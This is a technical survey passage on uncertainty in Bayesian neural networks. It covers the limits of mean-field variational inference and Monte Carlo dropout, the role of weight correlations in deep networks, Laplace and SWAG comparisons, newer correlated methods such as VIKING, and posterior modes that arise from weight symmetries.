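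- the segment passes through the origin, and r is closer to the origin than p and q are;
- the segment crosses a plane x_d = 0 at a right angle, and r is closer to that plane than p and q are.

Then Var[f(r)] ≤ Var[f(p)] + Var[f(q)].

**Theorem 2 (Monte Carlo dropout).** Apply dropout to the hidden units but not to the inputs. Then Var[f(x)] is a convex function of x.

If the standard deviation is 0.1 at each of two clusters on opposite sides of the origin and equally far from it, Theorem 1 limits it to about 0.14 anywhere between them. Under Theorem 2 the variance is convex, so on any segment it cannot exceed the larger of its two end values, and the limit is 0.1. Neither theorem depends on the data, the prior or the training method, so better training cannot remove these limits. To check this, Foong and colleagues trained networks of 50 units to match a target variance with a bump in the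 middle, without doing Bayesian inference. With both kinds of approximation, the variance was too low near the origin and too high away from it.

Theorem 2 has a short proof, which also shows where the missing dependence enters. Write the network as

f(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ ψ(aᵢ(x)) + b

where ψ is the ReLU, the wᵢ are the output weights, b is the output bias and aᵢ(x) is the input to hidden unit i, a linear function of x plus a constant. Let θ stand for all the weights and biases in the first layer. By the law of total variance,

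Var[f(x)] = E[ Var(f(x) | θ) ] + Var( E[f(x) | θ] )

Once θ is known, the only randomness left is in the output weights and bias. If the bias is independent of the weights, then

Var(f(x) | θ) = Σᵢ Var(wᵢ) ψ(aᵢ)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Cov(wᵢ, wⱼ) ψ(aᵢ)ψ(aⱼ) + Var(b)

This variance has the same form as in linear regression, with the hidden units as features. Independence removes the sum over pairs, leaving a sum of terms ψ(aᵢ)² with non-negative coefficients. Each ψ(aᵢ)² is convex because it is zero on one side of a boundary and rises quadratically on the other, so the sum is convex too. Averaging over θ preserves convexity. In Monte Carlo dropout the first-layer weights are fixed, so the second term of the total variance is zero, which completes the proof.

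The deleted covariances would allow the variance to rise between clusters of data and fall again. For example, two hidden units, ψ(x + 1) and ψ(x), could have output weights with variances 1 and 4 and covariance −2. At x = −1 both units output 0, so the variance is 0. At x = 0 only the first unit is active, and the variance is 1. At x = 1 the variance is 4 + 4 − 8 = 0. Without the covariance, it would be 8. Reducing it to 0.01 would then require the first output weight to have a variance of at most 0.0025, so the variance at x = 0 would also be at most 0.0025.

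Theorem 1 is harder to prove because the first-layer weights are also random, so the second term of the total variance no longer vanishes. Because the units are independent, this term is a sum of the variances Var[ψ(aᵢ)], each multiplied by the squared mean of its output weight. These variances need not be convex, but along the lines that the theorem covers, each one grows toward one end of the segment and is larger on that side than at the mirror-image point. Its value at r is therefore at most its value at that end. The bound is a sum because some of these variances grow toward p and others toward q.

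An experiment in the workshop paper isolated the effect of the output weights. Two ReLU networks used point estimates for the first layer. One had independent distributions over its output weights, and the other applied exact Bayesian linear regression, with its full covariance, to the output layer. A third network had independent distributions over all its weights. Both networks with independent distributions had a convex variance, and only the network with the full covariance was less certain in the gap between clusters. Dependence among the 50 or so output weights was therefore enough to restore the higher uncertainty there.

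### How large the error is

To measure the error, Foong and colleagues defined the overconfidence ratio at an input x as

γ(x) = √( Var_GP[f(x)] / Var_q[f(x)] )

where the numerator comes from the infinite-width Gaussian process and the denominator from the approximation being tested. A ratio of 1 means agreement, and a ratio above 1 means that the approximation is overconfident relative to the reference. They computed γ at 300 evenly spaced points on the line from (−1.2, −1.2) to (1.2, 1.2), which runs through both clusters and the gap, for networks with one to ten hidden layers of 50 units.

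HMC agreed closely with the Gaussian process for one and two hidden layers, the only depths at which the researchers could be confident it had converged. Between the clusters, MFVI and Monte Carlo dropout often had standard deviations about ten times too small. At the clusters, γ was somewhat below 1, so both methods were underconfident. This matches the linear-regression result, in which MFVI's uncertainty is too wide near the data and too narrow away from them.

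Extra depth did not reduce the error, although *Liberty or Depth* (2020) argues that independence does less harm in deeper networks. The size of the error did depend on the prior. In the main experiment, Foong and colleagues adjusted the prior at each depth to keep its standard deviation over functions between 10 and 15 at the clusters. With a much narrower prior, both methods were less overconfident in the gap and more underconfident at the data. With five inputs and randomly placed clusters, one-layer networks were also often more confident between the clusters than at them.

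### What the error costs when a model chooses its own data

In active learning, a model uses its uncertainty to choose which examples to have labelled. Foong and colleagues tested this on the Naval dataset, which concerns the maintenance of ship propulsion plants and has 14 inputs and 11,934 examples. Most of the variation in the inputs lies along a single direction, so many points lie roughly between others.

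Each model started with five random examples. It then added the example with the highest predictive variance, retrained, and repeated this 50 times. A control run added random examples instead. The table gives the root mean squared error on test data, averaged over 20 repetitions. A model that always predicts the mean would score about 1.

| Method and choice of examples | 1 hidden layer | 2 | 3 | 4 |
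|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process, highest variance | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Gaussian process, random | 0.12 | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| MFVI, highest variance | 0.94 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.31 |
| MFVI, random | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, highest variance | 0.69 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.45 |
| Monte Carlo dropout, random | 0.22 | 0.35 | 0.43 | 0.47 |

With one hidden layer and randomly chosen examples, MFVI had an error of 0.15, close to the Gaussian process's 0.12, so it could fit the data well enough. Choosing examples by the model's own variance raised MFVI's error to 0.94, barely better than predicting the mean, but cut the Gaussian process's error by a factor of three. MFVI never sampled many of the clusters, including all of those nearest the origin, and kept sampling clusters far away. By the end it was most confident about clusters it had never sampled, as one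 would expect from Theorem 1. Dropout failed for a different reason, which was that its uncertainty did not fall at clusters it had already sampled heavily, so it kept returning to them.

Deeper networks did less badly, and with four layers MFVI's own choices were about as good as random ones, partly because its error with random examples doubled between one layer and four. HMC was too slow to run at every step, so the comparison reflects both the effect of the approximation and any difference between 50 units and infinitely many. That difference is unlikely to explain a sixfold increase in error that appears only when MFVI picks the examples.

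### Two hidden layers can represent the uncertainty, but training loses it

With a second hidden layer the impossibility disappears.

**Theorem 3.** Let g be any continuous function and h any continuous non-negative function on a closed and bounded set of inputs. Then for any ε > 0 there is a ReLU network with two hidden layers and independent Gaussian weights whose output has mean within ε of g and variance within ε of h everywhere on the set. The same is true of Monte Carlo dropout if dropout is not applied to the inputs.

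For Gaussian weights the proof constructs such a network. The second hidden layer needs only two units. By making the variances in the earlier layers tiny, one can treat these units as ordinary functions of x, and a wide enough first layer can make them approximate any continuous function. Let the first unit compute g(x) minus its minimum and the second compute √h(x). Give the first output weight a mean of 1 and almost no variance, give the second a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and let the output bias add back the minimum of g. The output is then approximately

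f(x) ≈ g(x) + z√h(x)

where z is a single standard Gaussian variable. Its mean is g and its variance is h.

This construction matches the uncertainty at each input but not the correlations between inputs. Because all the randomness comes from a single number z, the errors at any two inputs are perfectly correlated. If the data had two gaps, a reference posterior would normally allow the function to be high in one and low in the other, which this network cannot do. Theorem 3 covers only means and variances, as Foong and colleagues point out. The theorem also concerns what an approximation can represent, not what training will find.

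To test training from a favorable start, they first trained a network with two hidden layers of 50 units to match the mean and variance of the Gaussian process directly, including the higher variance in the gap. They then shifted from this target to the standard variational objective over tens of thousands of steps, and trained on that objective alone for another 100,000. The extra uncertainty in the gap disappeared for both MFVI and dropout.

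If the only problem had been that the optimiser could not find a good solution, starting it at one should have helped. Instead, the optimiser moved away, which means that the objective favoured a solution without the extra uncertainty. For MFVI, minimising the reverse KL divergence to the posterior is the same as maximising

Σₙ E_q[ log p(yₙ | xₙ, w) ] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term depends only on predictions at the training inputs, so uncertainty in the gap does not directly improve it. The second term penalises weights whose distributions are far from the prior. In the construction above, nearly all the active weights need tiny variances, and each weight whose standard deviation is a thousandth of the prior's adds at least 6.4 to the penalty. Foong and colleagues made the shift gradual because they expected the matched networks to have a large penalty.

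They conclude that the objective is at least partly responsible. Their test used one small dataset and does not rule out some other independent distribution that would score well and keep the uncertainty. The objective does not have this effect on every family of distributions. In the workshop paper, a one-layer network trained with the same objective but with a full covariance matrix became less certain in the gap. Ober and Aitchison (2020), in *Global inducing point variational posteriors for Bayesian neural networks*, kept the objective and made each layer's weights depend on those of the layers before it. With two hidden layers, their method's uncertainty in the gap was the closest to HMC's among the methods they compared. The objective removes the uncertainty when keeping it would worsen the score too much, which happens when the family treats the weights as independent.

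### Does linearised Laplace succeed because of its covariance?

The workshop paper found a much older method that does better, a form of the Laplace approximation. One can make predictions by drawing weights from the Laplace Gaussian, centred on the trained weights ŵ, and running the network with each draw, which the paper calls sampled Laplace. Linearised Laplace instead replaces the network with its tangent at ŵ,

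f(x, w) ≈ f(x, ŵ) + g(x)ᵀ(w − ŵ)

where g(x) is now the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. The problem becomes a linear regression with g(x) as its features, and the predictive variance is σ² + g(x)ᵀΣg(x), where Σ is the covariance of the Laplace Gaussian. On a one-dimensional dataset with two clusters, linearised Laplace and HMC were both confident at the data and less so in the gap. MFVI's error bars were about the same size in both places.

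The paper also used nine real regression datasets from the UCI repository. Each "gap split" sorts the data by one input, holds out the middle third as a test set and trains on the rest, with one split for every input. The usual random splits do not test in-between uncertainty, because every test point has training points all around it. MFVI had no particular trouble with the gap splits on seven of the nine datasets, but it failed badly on Naval and Energy. The table gives the average log-likelihood per test point for networks with one hidden layer of 50 tanh units. Higher values are better.

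| Method | Covariance | Naval, random split | Naval, gap split | Energy, random split | Energy, gap split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trained network | none | 5.5 | −260.3 | −1.1 | −104.5 |
| MFVI | diagonal | 5.8 | −385.3 | −0.8 | −100.2 |
| Full-covariance variational inference | full | 3.4 | 2.2 | −1.8 | −9.2 |
| Sampled Laplace | full | 3.2 | 2.2 | −2.8 | −14.1 |
| Linearised Laplace | full | 6.4 | −15.7 | −0.8 | −6.5 |

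A score of −385 on Naval corresponds to errors of nearly 30 predicted standard deviations. MFVI did no better there than a single network with no weight uncertainty. These predictions are overconfident relative to the data, so on these two datasets the error in the posterior leads to wrong predictions made with high confidence.

All three methods with a full covariance avoided the collapse, including two that do not use linearisation, so the covariance looks like the reason for the improvement in the gap. However, those two methods also did poorly on the random splits. They were too uncertain in general, and a model that is uncertain everywhere will pass a test for overconfidence. Linearised Laplace was the only method that did well on the random splits and avoided the worst failures on the gap splits, though its score of −15.7 on Naval is still poor.

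Linearisation mainly corrects the poor fit that comes from running the original network with weights drawn from the Laplace Gaussian. *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* (Immer, Korzepa and Bauer, 2020) illustrates this with a two-parameter classifier whose exact posterior allows only positive slopes. The Laplace Gaussian is symmetric, so it also covers some negative slopes. With those slopes, the original network reverses its predictions, while the tangent extends the network's behaviour near ŵ and still gives sensible predictions. On each of eight small classification datasets with random splits, linearised predictions with only a diagonal covariance beat sampled predictions from the full Laplace Gaussian. Linearising with a full covariance helped further. On a digit-recognition task, for example, it reduced the negative log-likelihood from 0.41 to 0.25,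 but a single trained network scored 0.09. For inputs like the training data, linearisation matters more than modelling dependence between weights, and neither guarantees an improvement over having no weight uncertainty.

The workshop paper's table lacks a linearised method with a diagonal covariance, which would separate the two explanations in the gap. Daxberger, Nalisnick and colleagues (2020) made that comparison in *Bayesian Deep Learning via Subnetwork Inference*. They trained one network with two hidden layers of 50 ReLU units on a one-dimensional dataset with two clusters. They used linearised predictions throughout, so every version had the same mean and only the covariance differed. The full covariance over all 2,600 weights gave clear uncertainty between the clusters, while the diagonal version lost much of it. A full covariance over a small subset of the weights, with the rest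 fixed, kept more of it than the diagonal version did over the whole network, even when they chose the subset at random. They show the result only as plotted curves for one dataset, without HMC as a reference, but it is the cleanest available test of dependence alone, and it supports the covariance explanation.

Assuming that weights are independent can also do harm when choosing which subset of them to keep. Daxberger and colleagues recommend keeping the weights with the largest individual variances, which ignores how weights vary together. *Optimality of Sub-network Laplace Approximations* (2026) found that the predictive intervals from this rule covered too few of the outcomes at every subset size on a large regression dataset. A rule that accounted for correlations did better.

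### How far the evidence reaches

These results come mostly from regression with few inputs and networks with 50 units per layer. Theorem 1 weakens quickly as inputs are added. Foong and colleagues extend it from lines to boxes centred on the origin, where the variance at any point is at most the sum of the variances at the corners. A box has 4 corners with two inputs but 16,384 with the 14 inputs of the Naval dataset, so the bound is too loose to rule out almost anything. In high dimensions few points lie strictly between others, and the active-learning result is evidence for a related problem that the theorem does not cover.

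The choice of hidden unit also matters. The proof of Theorem 2 works for any activation function whose square is convex, including ReLU. The workshop paper mentions an earlier mean-field network that appeared uncertain between clusters. It used radial basis functions, which respond only to nearby inputs, so uncertainty about a unit in the gap has little effect on the fit at the data.

Later work has used the same test on networks that are not much bigger. *ELBOing Stein* (2024), for instance, holds out only the middle 10% of the data and adds a long run of a self-tuning form of HMC as a reference, but still uses one hidden layer. Daxberger and colleagues estimate that storing a full covariance for ResNet-18, an image classifier with 11.2 million weights, would take about 500 terabytes. Researchers therefore cannot repeat the cleanest comparison on networks of that size.

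## Whether modelling weight correlations improves uncertainty in deep networks

When a network is too large for a full covariance matrix, researchers can still run a rougher version of that comparison. They can fit a deep network once with independent weights and once with an approximation that keeps some correlations, then compare the predictions. If ignoring the dependence between weights makes networks overconfident, restoring it should lower their confidence where it was too high.

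In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal predict that modelling weight correlations will make little difference in deep networks. They accept that assuming independent weights is a serious restriction with one hidden layer. But users need the right distribution over functions, and a deep network can have a complicated one even when its weight distribution is simple.

### How independent weights create correlations

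Their argument starts with linear networks, which have no nonlinear functions between layers. Such a network multiplies the input by one weight matrix after another, so it computes the same function as a single matrix, the product of them all. With two weight matrices U and V, the entry of the product in row a and column b is

m_ab = Σᵢ u_ai v_ib

Suppose all the entries of U and V are independent. Two entries in the same row of the product share the weights u_ai, and two entries in the same column share the weights v_ib, so in both cases they can be correlated. Entries that share neither a row nor a column have no weights in common, so they are uncorrelated.

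Adding a third matrix T in front gives m_ab = Σᵢⱼ t_ai u_ij v_jb, and every entry of the product now depends on all the weights in U. The covariance between any two entries m_ab and m_cd then includes the sum

Σᵢⱼ E[t_ai] E[t_ci] Var(u_ij) E[v_jb] E[v_jd]

If all the means are positive, every term in the covariance is positive, so the covariance is too. This proves Proposition 1, which states that with three or more layers of independent weights, every pair of entries in the product can be correlated.

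Proposition 2 covers the case where T and V are fixed and the entries of U are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The product then has a matrix-variate Gaussian distribution, the kind that Kronecker-factored approximations use for a layer. Suitable choices of T, V and the means of U give any distribution of this kind. A linear network with independent weights can therefore match a shallower linear network with Kronecker-factored covariances.

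The two-weight ridge makes a small example. Let b₁ and b₂ be independent weights with variance 1, and put a layer of fixed weights before them, so that

f = b₁(x₁ − 0.9x₂) + b₂(0.436x₂)

The weight on x₁ is now b₁ and the weight on x₂ is −0.9b₁ + 0.436b₂. Each has variance 1 and their correlation is −0.9, as in the ridge. However, this works only because the weights in the added layer are fixed. The variational objective heavily penalises weights with little or no variance, so it discourages this arrangement.

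A ReLU network is linear in a small region around almost any input, so it has a product matrix there. Farquhar, Smith and Gal use this to analyse nonlinear networks. They prove that independent weights can correlate every pair of entries in this local matrix if the activation function is never exactly zero, as with the leaky ReLU, which has a small slope where the ReLU is flat. Mean-field networks that they trained on FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, had visible correlations in their product matrices. This is weak evidence that training finds a good approximation, because they could not construct a network without such correlations. The correlations may therefore not match those of the exact posterior.

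Foong and colleagues' universality theorem covers only the mean and variance of the output, but Proposition 4 of *Liberty or Depth* covers the whole predictive distribution of a regression model, provided that it has a continuous density that is never zero. A wide enough network with two hidden layers and independent weights can match that density as closely as desired for inputs in a closed and bounded set. The published version of the paper adds this restriction on the inputs. The proof uses a standard way of generating random numbers. If F is the cumulative distribution function of the target and z is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, then F⁻¹(z) has the target distribution. The network carries one random number forward alongside the input, and its later layers approximate the right F⁻¹ for each input. As in Foong and colleagues' construction, the network uses the same random number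 for every input, so the dependence between predictions at different inputs is still wrong.

The paper also explains why training may not find such a solution. A close match may need enormous width and tiny weight variances, and both can make the variational objective very poor. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (Farquhar, 2022), a doctoral thesis that extends this work, states that it does not prove or demonstrate that variational inference finds these nearly optimal predictions.

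*Liberty or Depth* includes one example of in-between uncertainty in trained networks. The researchers fitted networks with 100 units per layer to two separated clusters of 750 points each. With one hidden layer, MFVI showed almost no extra uncertainty in the gap. With three, it showed some, though less than HMC. But the researchers tried temperatures between 0.1 and 100, and they list 65 for this experiment. With the usual definition of temperature, that setting greatly flattens the posterior and widens the uncertainty, so the example does not show what the standard objective produces. When Foong and colleagues used the standard objective, the extra uncertainty disappeared during training.

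### Are the weights of deep networks correlated?

The exact posterior of a deep network might also contain little weight correlation for an approximation to discard. Farquhar, Smith and Gal looked for evidence of this by running HMC on the two-moons task, in which a network must separate points on two interlocking crescents. They trained on 500 points and compared networks with one to ten hidden layers, adjusting the width so that each had about 1,000 weights. At each depth they collected 1,000 HMC draws and repeated this 20 times.

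The draws sometimes fell into several clusters, so the researchers kept only the dominant one. They fitted a Gaussian with a full covariance matrix to it, and then an independent Gaussian with the variances MFVI would choose. They measured the cost of independence in two ways:

- **Wasserstein gap:** how much further the independent Gaussian is from the HMC draws than the full one is, where distance is the least effort needed to move one distribution's probability onto the other.
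- **KL gap:** KL(full ‖ independent), the information lost by replacing the full Gaussian with the independent one. For the two-weight ridge this is 3.4 nats, the natural-log unit of information.

In ReLU, leaky ReLU and linear networks, both gaps were large with one hidden layer and shrank rapidly as depth increased. The researchers conclude that deep networks have modes, or peaks of the posterior, in which the weights are approximately independent.

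There are several reasons to be cautious about the HMC results. Every chain started at the optimum of a mean-field approximation to help it find a mode quickly, so the chains explored regions that already suited independent weights. The chains also sampled less reliably in deep ReLU networks, whose test accuracy fell from 99.1% with one hidden layer to 74.6% with ten. The Wasserstein gap is in the units of the weights, so it also shrinks if the draws are less spread out.

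The size of the KL gap is another reason to doubt the estimates. In the shallowest networks the gap is tens of billions of nats, whereas 500 independent pairs of weights, each as strongly correlated as the ridge, would give about 1,700. A covariance matrix estimated from 1,000 draws of about 1,000 weights is singular or nearly so, even if the weights are truly independent, and this makes the KL gap enormous. The numbers of draws and weights are about the same at every depth, so this problem alone need not produce the decline, but it makes the size of the gap nearly meaningless.

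Farquhar later examined other researchers' published HMC draws for larger image and text classifiers, and found mostly diagonal covariances, with more correlation in the middle and later layers of a residual network. But each chain had only 150 to 400 draws, and correlations too weak to see in so few draws can still matter. If 1,000 weights have variance 1 and every pair has correlation 0.01, the variance in the direction where they all increase together is 11 under the exact posterior and about 1 under MFVI. A correlation estimated from 150 draws has a standard error of about 0.08, so a plot of the estimated covariance matrix would look diagonal.

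### Diagonal and structured covariances on benchmarks

If assuming independent weights does little harm in deep networks, diagonal and structured approximations should perform about equally well on real tasks. The smallest test in *Liberty or Depth* used the Iris dataset of flower measurements, with 100 training and 50 test examples and networks of four units per layer. With one hidden layer, variational inference with a full covariance matrix for each layer had a lower test cross-entropy than MFVI. With two or more, they were about equal. Many training runs failed, so the comparison uses only the 10 best of 100 runs for each method, and it rests on very few test points.

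They also trained residual networks of different depths on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. They fitted SWAG twice from each training run, with its usual low-rank covariance and with a diagonal one. Accuracy and negative log-likelihood did not differ noticeably between the two versions. This is one of the fairest comparisons available because both versions came from the same run, but the researchers did not report calibration for it.

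They did report calibration for larger networks, using other groups' published results. The table pairs each diagonal method with a structured one on the same network. Lower values are better.

| Data and network | Methods (diagonal / structured) | NLL, diagonal | NLL, structured | ECE, diagonal | ECE, structured |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, DenseNet-161 | diagonal SWAG / SWAG | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.046 | 0.020 |
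| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | diagonal SWAG / SWAG | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.057 | 0.028 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-18 | VOGN / Noisy K-FAC | 1.37 | 1.44 | 0.029 | 0.080 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | diagonal SWAG / SWAG | 0.220 | 0.202 | 0.027 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-10, PreResNet-164 | diagonal SWAG / SWAG | 0.125 | 0.123 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | diagonal SWAG / SWAG | 0.108 | 0.112 | 0.005 | 0.009 |

Low-rank SWAG had about half the ECE of diagonal SWAG on both ImageNet networks, and lower ECE on two of the three CIFAR-10 networks. Farquhar, Smith and Gal describe the differences as marginal, which is fair for accuracy and likelihood but not for calibration on ImageNet.

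VOGN, an optimiser that carries out MFVI with a diagonal covariance, outperformed Noisy K-FAC, a variational method with a Kronecker-factored covariance. However, the two use different training algorithms, so the difference could be due to training rather than to the covariance. The Noisy K-FAC figures also come from the paper that presents the VOGN results, with no measure of variation between runs.

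The SWAG results show that keeping some correlations can improve calibration, but not that losing them causes overconfidence. The ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so diagonal SWAG's higher values could come from either. The theory for linear regression suggests underconfidence. Diagonal SWAG keeps each weight's variance and drops only the covariances, which on the ridge makes predictions too uncertain for inputs like the training data. The ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test images resemble the training images. If the same happens in these networks, the low-rank covariance improved calibration by making predictions more confident.

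Foong and colleagues judge approximations by a stricter standard than benchmark scores. They require that the family of distributions contain a good approximation and that the method select it. By a good approximation they mean one that reproduces the features of the exact predictive distribution that matter for the task. A small distance between weight distributions does not establish this, and neither does a good test score, since a poor prior and a poor approximation might together score well.

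Farquhar rejects closeness to the exact posterior as the standard. Different measures of distance to the posterior rank the same approximations differently, and none is uniquely correct, so Farquhar argues for judging an approximation by how well its predictions serve a particular task on particular data. The two sides use different senses of overconfidence, since Foong and colleagues ask whether the approximation is overconfident relative to the exact posterior, while Farquhar asks, in effect, whether it does badly relative to the data. Diagonal SWAG can do well on familiar test images even if its uncertainty between clusters of data is much too small, because those images rarely expose the error.

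### Confidence far from the training data

Even independent weights reduce one kind of overconfidence in deep networks. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that an ordinary ReLU classifier assigns a probability close to 1 to one class as an input moves far from the origin. This happens because the network is linear far enough out in any direction, so its logit (the score it converts into a probability) grows in proportion to the distance.

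Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, studied what happens when only the output weights have a Gaussian distribution, with mean μ and covariance Σ. Write φ for the features that the earlier layers compute from the input. In a classifier with two classes, the averaged probability is approximately the logistic function of

z = μᵀφ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ)

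Without weight uncertainty, Σ is zero and z grows without limit as φ does. With it, the standard deviation in the denominator grows as fast as the numerator, so z levels off. Since μᵀφ is at most ‖μ‖‖φ‖ and φᵀΣφ is at least λ_min‖φ‖², where λ_min is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ, the limit satisfies

|z| ≤ ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min)

This bound depends on the covariance only through its smallest eigenvalue. For independent weights, this is the smallest weight variance, so a diagonal covariance is enough. The overconfidence that Kristiadi and colleagues analyse comes from having no weight uncertainty, and correlations are not needed to remove it.

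They still affect how much confidence remains. Treat the two weights of the ridge as the output layer of a classifier with mean (1, 0), whose two features can take either sign. The limiting confidence depends on the direction in which the features grow:

| Distribution over the output weights | Along (1, 1) | Along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 100% | 100% |
| MFVI | 93% | 93% |
| Exact posterior | 97% | 69% |

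MFVI removes the certainty in both directions but is still much too confident along (1, −1), the direction the data constrain least.

The bound can also be too weak to be useful. If μ has length 1 and the smallest variance is 1, confidence cannot exceed 83%, but if the smallest variance is 0.01, the limit rises above 99.9999%. For the Laplace approximation, Kristiadi and colleagues prove that a larger prior variance lowers confidence, but this also happens on familiar inputs, where predictions can become underconfident. Their last-layer theorem concerns inputs that move outward without limit, so it does not rule out the overconfidence that Foong and colleagues found between clusters.

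### Recent methods that keep correlations

Newer methods can represent correlations between all the weights of a large network without storing a covariance matrix. Fadel, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *VIKING*, start from the observation that large networks have many directions in weight space that leave the loss on every training example unchanged, at least for small steps. They call the set of these directions the kernel. Their Gaussian has one variance for all directions in the kernel and another for all the remaining directions:

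Σ = s²_ker P + s²_im (I − P)

Here P is the matrix that projects a weight vector onto the kernel. To draw a sample, the method generates independent noise for every weight, splits it into the parts inside and outside the kernel, and scales each part by its own standard deviation. It finds the split by solving a system of linear equations, which requires extra backward passes through the network for each sample.

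This family contains the exact posterior when all the training inputs of the ridge lie on the line x₁ = x₂. The variance is 1.9 along the kernel direction (1, −1) and 0.1 along (1, 1). Two variances are enough because they apply along these directions, whereas MFVI can set variances only along the axes of the individual weights.

Fadel and colleagues compared VIKING with IVON, the mean-field optimiser that Odgers and colleagues used in their network experiment. Their results include accuracy and average confidence, so here we can tell whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The table gives average confidence minus accuracy, in percentage points, and the negative log-likelihood, both averaged over three runs. A positive difference means overconfidence.

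| Dataset | Gap, single network | Gap, IVON | Gap, VIKING | NLL, single network | NLL, IVON | NLL, VIKING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | +1.0 | +0.1 | +0.1 | 0.070 | 0.043 | 0.055 |
| Fashion-MNIST | +5.9 | +2.9 | +2.8 | 0.410 | 0.335 | 0.332 |
| SVHN | +1.6 | −5.5 | +0.4 | 0.201 | 0.302 | 0.177 |
| CIFAR-10 | +4.5 | −7.2 | +1.6 | 0.536 | 0.817 | 0.407 |
| Imagenette | +3.1 | −2.7 | +1.9 | 0.481 | 0.656 | 0.403 |

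On the last three datasets, the mean-field network was underconfident and had a worse likelihood than a single trained network. VIKING was more confident than IVON on all three and did much better. Restoring the correlations therefore improved the predictions by raising their confidence, as the linear theory predicts for inputs like the training data. The overconfidence claim predicts the opposite for ordinary test data. The networks for SVHN and CIFAR-10 had about 220,000 weights, and the one for Imagenette had 21.7 million. On CIFAR-10, Fadel and colleagues also found that IVON had learned nearly the same variance for every weight, as one would expect if the data had barely changed most of the variances.

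The paper also reports an ECE for each method, but some of these values are impossible under the usual definition. The single network on MNIST has a reported ECE of 0.247, with 98.6% accuracy and 99.6% average confidence. The usual ECE cannot exceed the error rate plus the average shortfall of confidence from 100%, a sum of 0.018 here. The difference between average confidence and accuracy is safer to use, although overconfidence and underconfidence can cancel in it, as they can in the signed ECE.

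A network should be more uncertain about unfamiliar inputs, and modelling correlations helped with this, as the overconfidence claim suggests. Fadel and colleagues measured how well the variance of the predicted probabilities separates familiar images from those of another dataset. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), the probability that a random unfamiliar image gets a higher variance than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. For networks trained on MNIST or Fashion-MNIST, VIKING scored higher than IVON on five of six pairs of datasets. When the network had trained on Fashion-MNIST and the unfamiliar images were MNIST digits, VIKING scored 0.90 and IVON 0.80. AUROC depends only on how the images are ranked, so it does not show whether either method's confidence on unfamiliar images was at the right level.

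Modelling weight correlations does not guarantee good calibration. The same experiments include an earlier method by Miani and colleagues that also correlates all the weights, but allows variation only inside the kernel of a trained network. On CIFAR-10, its average confidence was 70.1% while its accuracy was 85.5%, and its negative log-likelihood was 2.64, more than three times IVON's.

*Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* makes each weight matrix the product of two thin matrices with independent entries. The weights become correlated in the same way as in the product of two matrices in the depth argument, so two weights can be correlated only if they share a row or a column. The paper compares this low-rank model with an ordinary mean-field network on predicting deaths in intensive care, forecasting air pollution in Beijing and classifying the sentiment of film reviews. The out-of-distribution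 inputs were newborn patients, data from another Chinese city and news articles, respectively.

| Task | Calibration or likelihood, mean-field | Calibration or likelihood, low-rank | Out-of-distribution AUROC, mean-field | Out-of-distribution AUROC, low-rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | NLL 0.401 | NLL 0.433 | 0.770 | 0.802 |
| Air pollution | ECE 0.111 | ECE 0.114 | 0.492 | 0.710 |
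| Film reviews | NLL 0.552 | NLL 0.527 | 0.622 | 0.640 |

The low-rank model detected unfamiliar inputs better on all three tasks, but only the difference for air pollution was large compared with the variation between runs. On familiar data, it was slightly worse on two tasks and better on one. Both models' prediction intervals covered 79% of outcomes in the air-pollution task.

These differences may not come from the correlations, because the low-rank model also has far fewer parameters. For film reviews it had 1.5 million, against 19.8 million for the mean-field network. The mean-field network probably trained poorly, since it reached only 75.2% accuracy there, against 81.2% for an ordinary network. Farquhar describes a cause of such failures that is unrelated to correlation. A draw of D independent Gaussian weights almost always lies about √D standard deviations from the mean, which makes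 the gradients noisy. This distance is about 3,100 standard deviations for the mean-field network's 9.9 million weights and about 860 for the low-rank model's 0.7 million factor weights.

The same construction suits the fine-tuning of large language models. Low-rank adapters leave a pretrained network's weights fixed and add a trainable product of two thin matrices to some of its weight matrices. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* cites several Bayesian versions as related work. Even if the weights in the two thin matrices are independent, the added weights can be correlated within each row and column. But the pretrained weights have no variance, so such an adapter cannot represent uncertainty about them, whatever correlations it includes.

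## Symmetry, width and multiple modes

The exact posterior of a neural network has many modes, because many settings of the weights compute the same function. A single Gaussian, even with a full covariance matrix, describes how weights vary around one centre. It therefore cannot represent the strong dependence between weights that the multiple modes create, though much of this dependence has no effect on predictions.

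### Changing the weights without changing the function

Gelberg, van der Ouderaa and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Inference Failures Under Model Symmetries*, use the smallest network that shows the problem. It has one input and two hidden ReLU units, with both output weights fixed at 1:

f(x) = max(0, w₁x) + max(0, w₂x)

Suppose the data come from the function 2|x|. The weights (2, −2) fit them, with the first unit handling positive inputs and the second handling negative ones. The weights (−2, 2) compute the same function with the units' roles swapped. The usual Gaussian prior gives both settings the same density, so the exact posterior has two equivalent peaks.

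If the standard deviation around each peak is 0.1, each weight has a standard deviation of about 2 over the whole posterior, and the correlation between the two weights is −0.998. An independent Gaussian centred on one peak gets both numbers badly wrong, but its predictions are almost exactly right. This is because the two weights are independent near (2, −2), where positive inputs constrain only w₁ and negative inputs only w₂, and the other peak represents the same functions.

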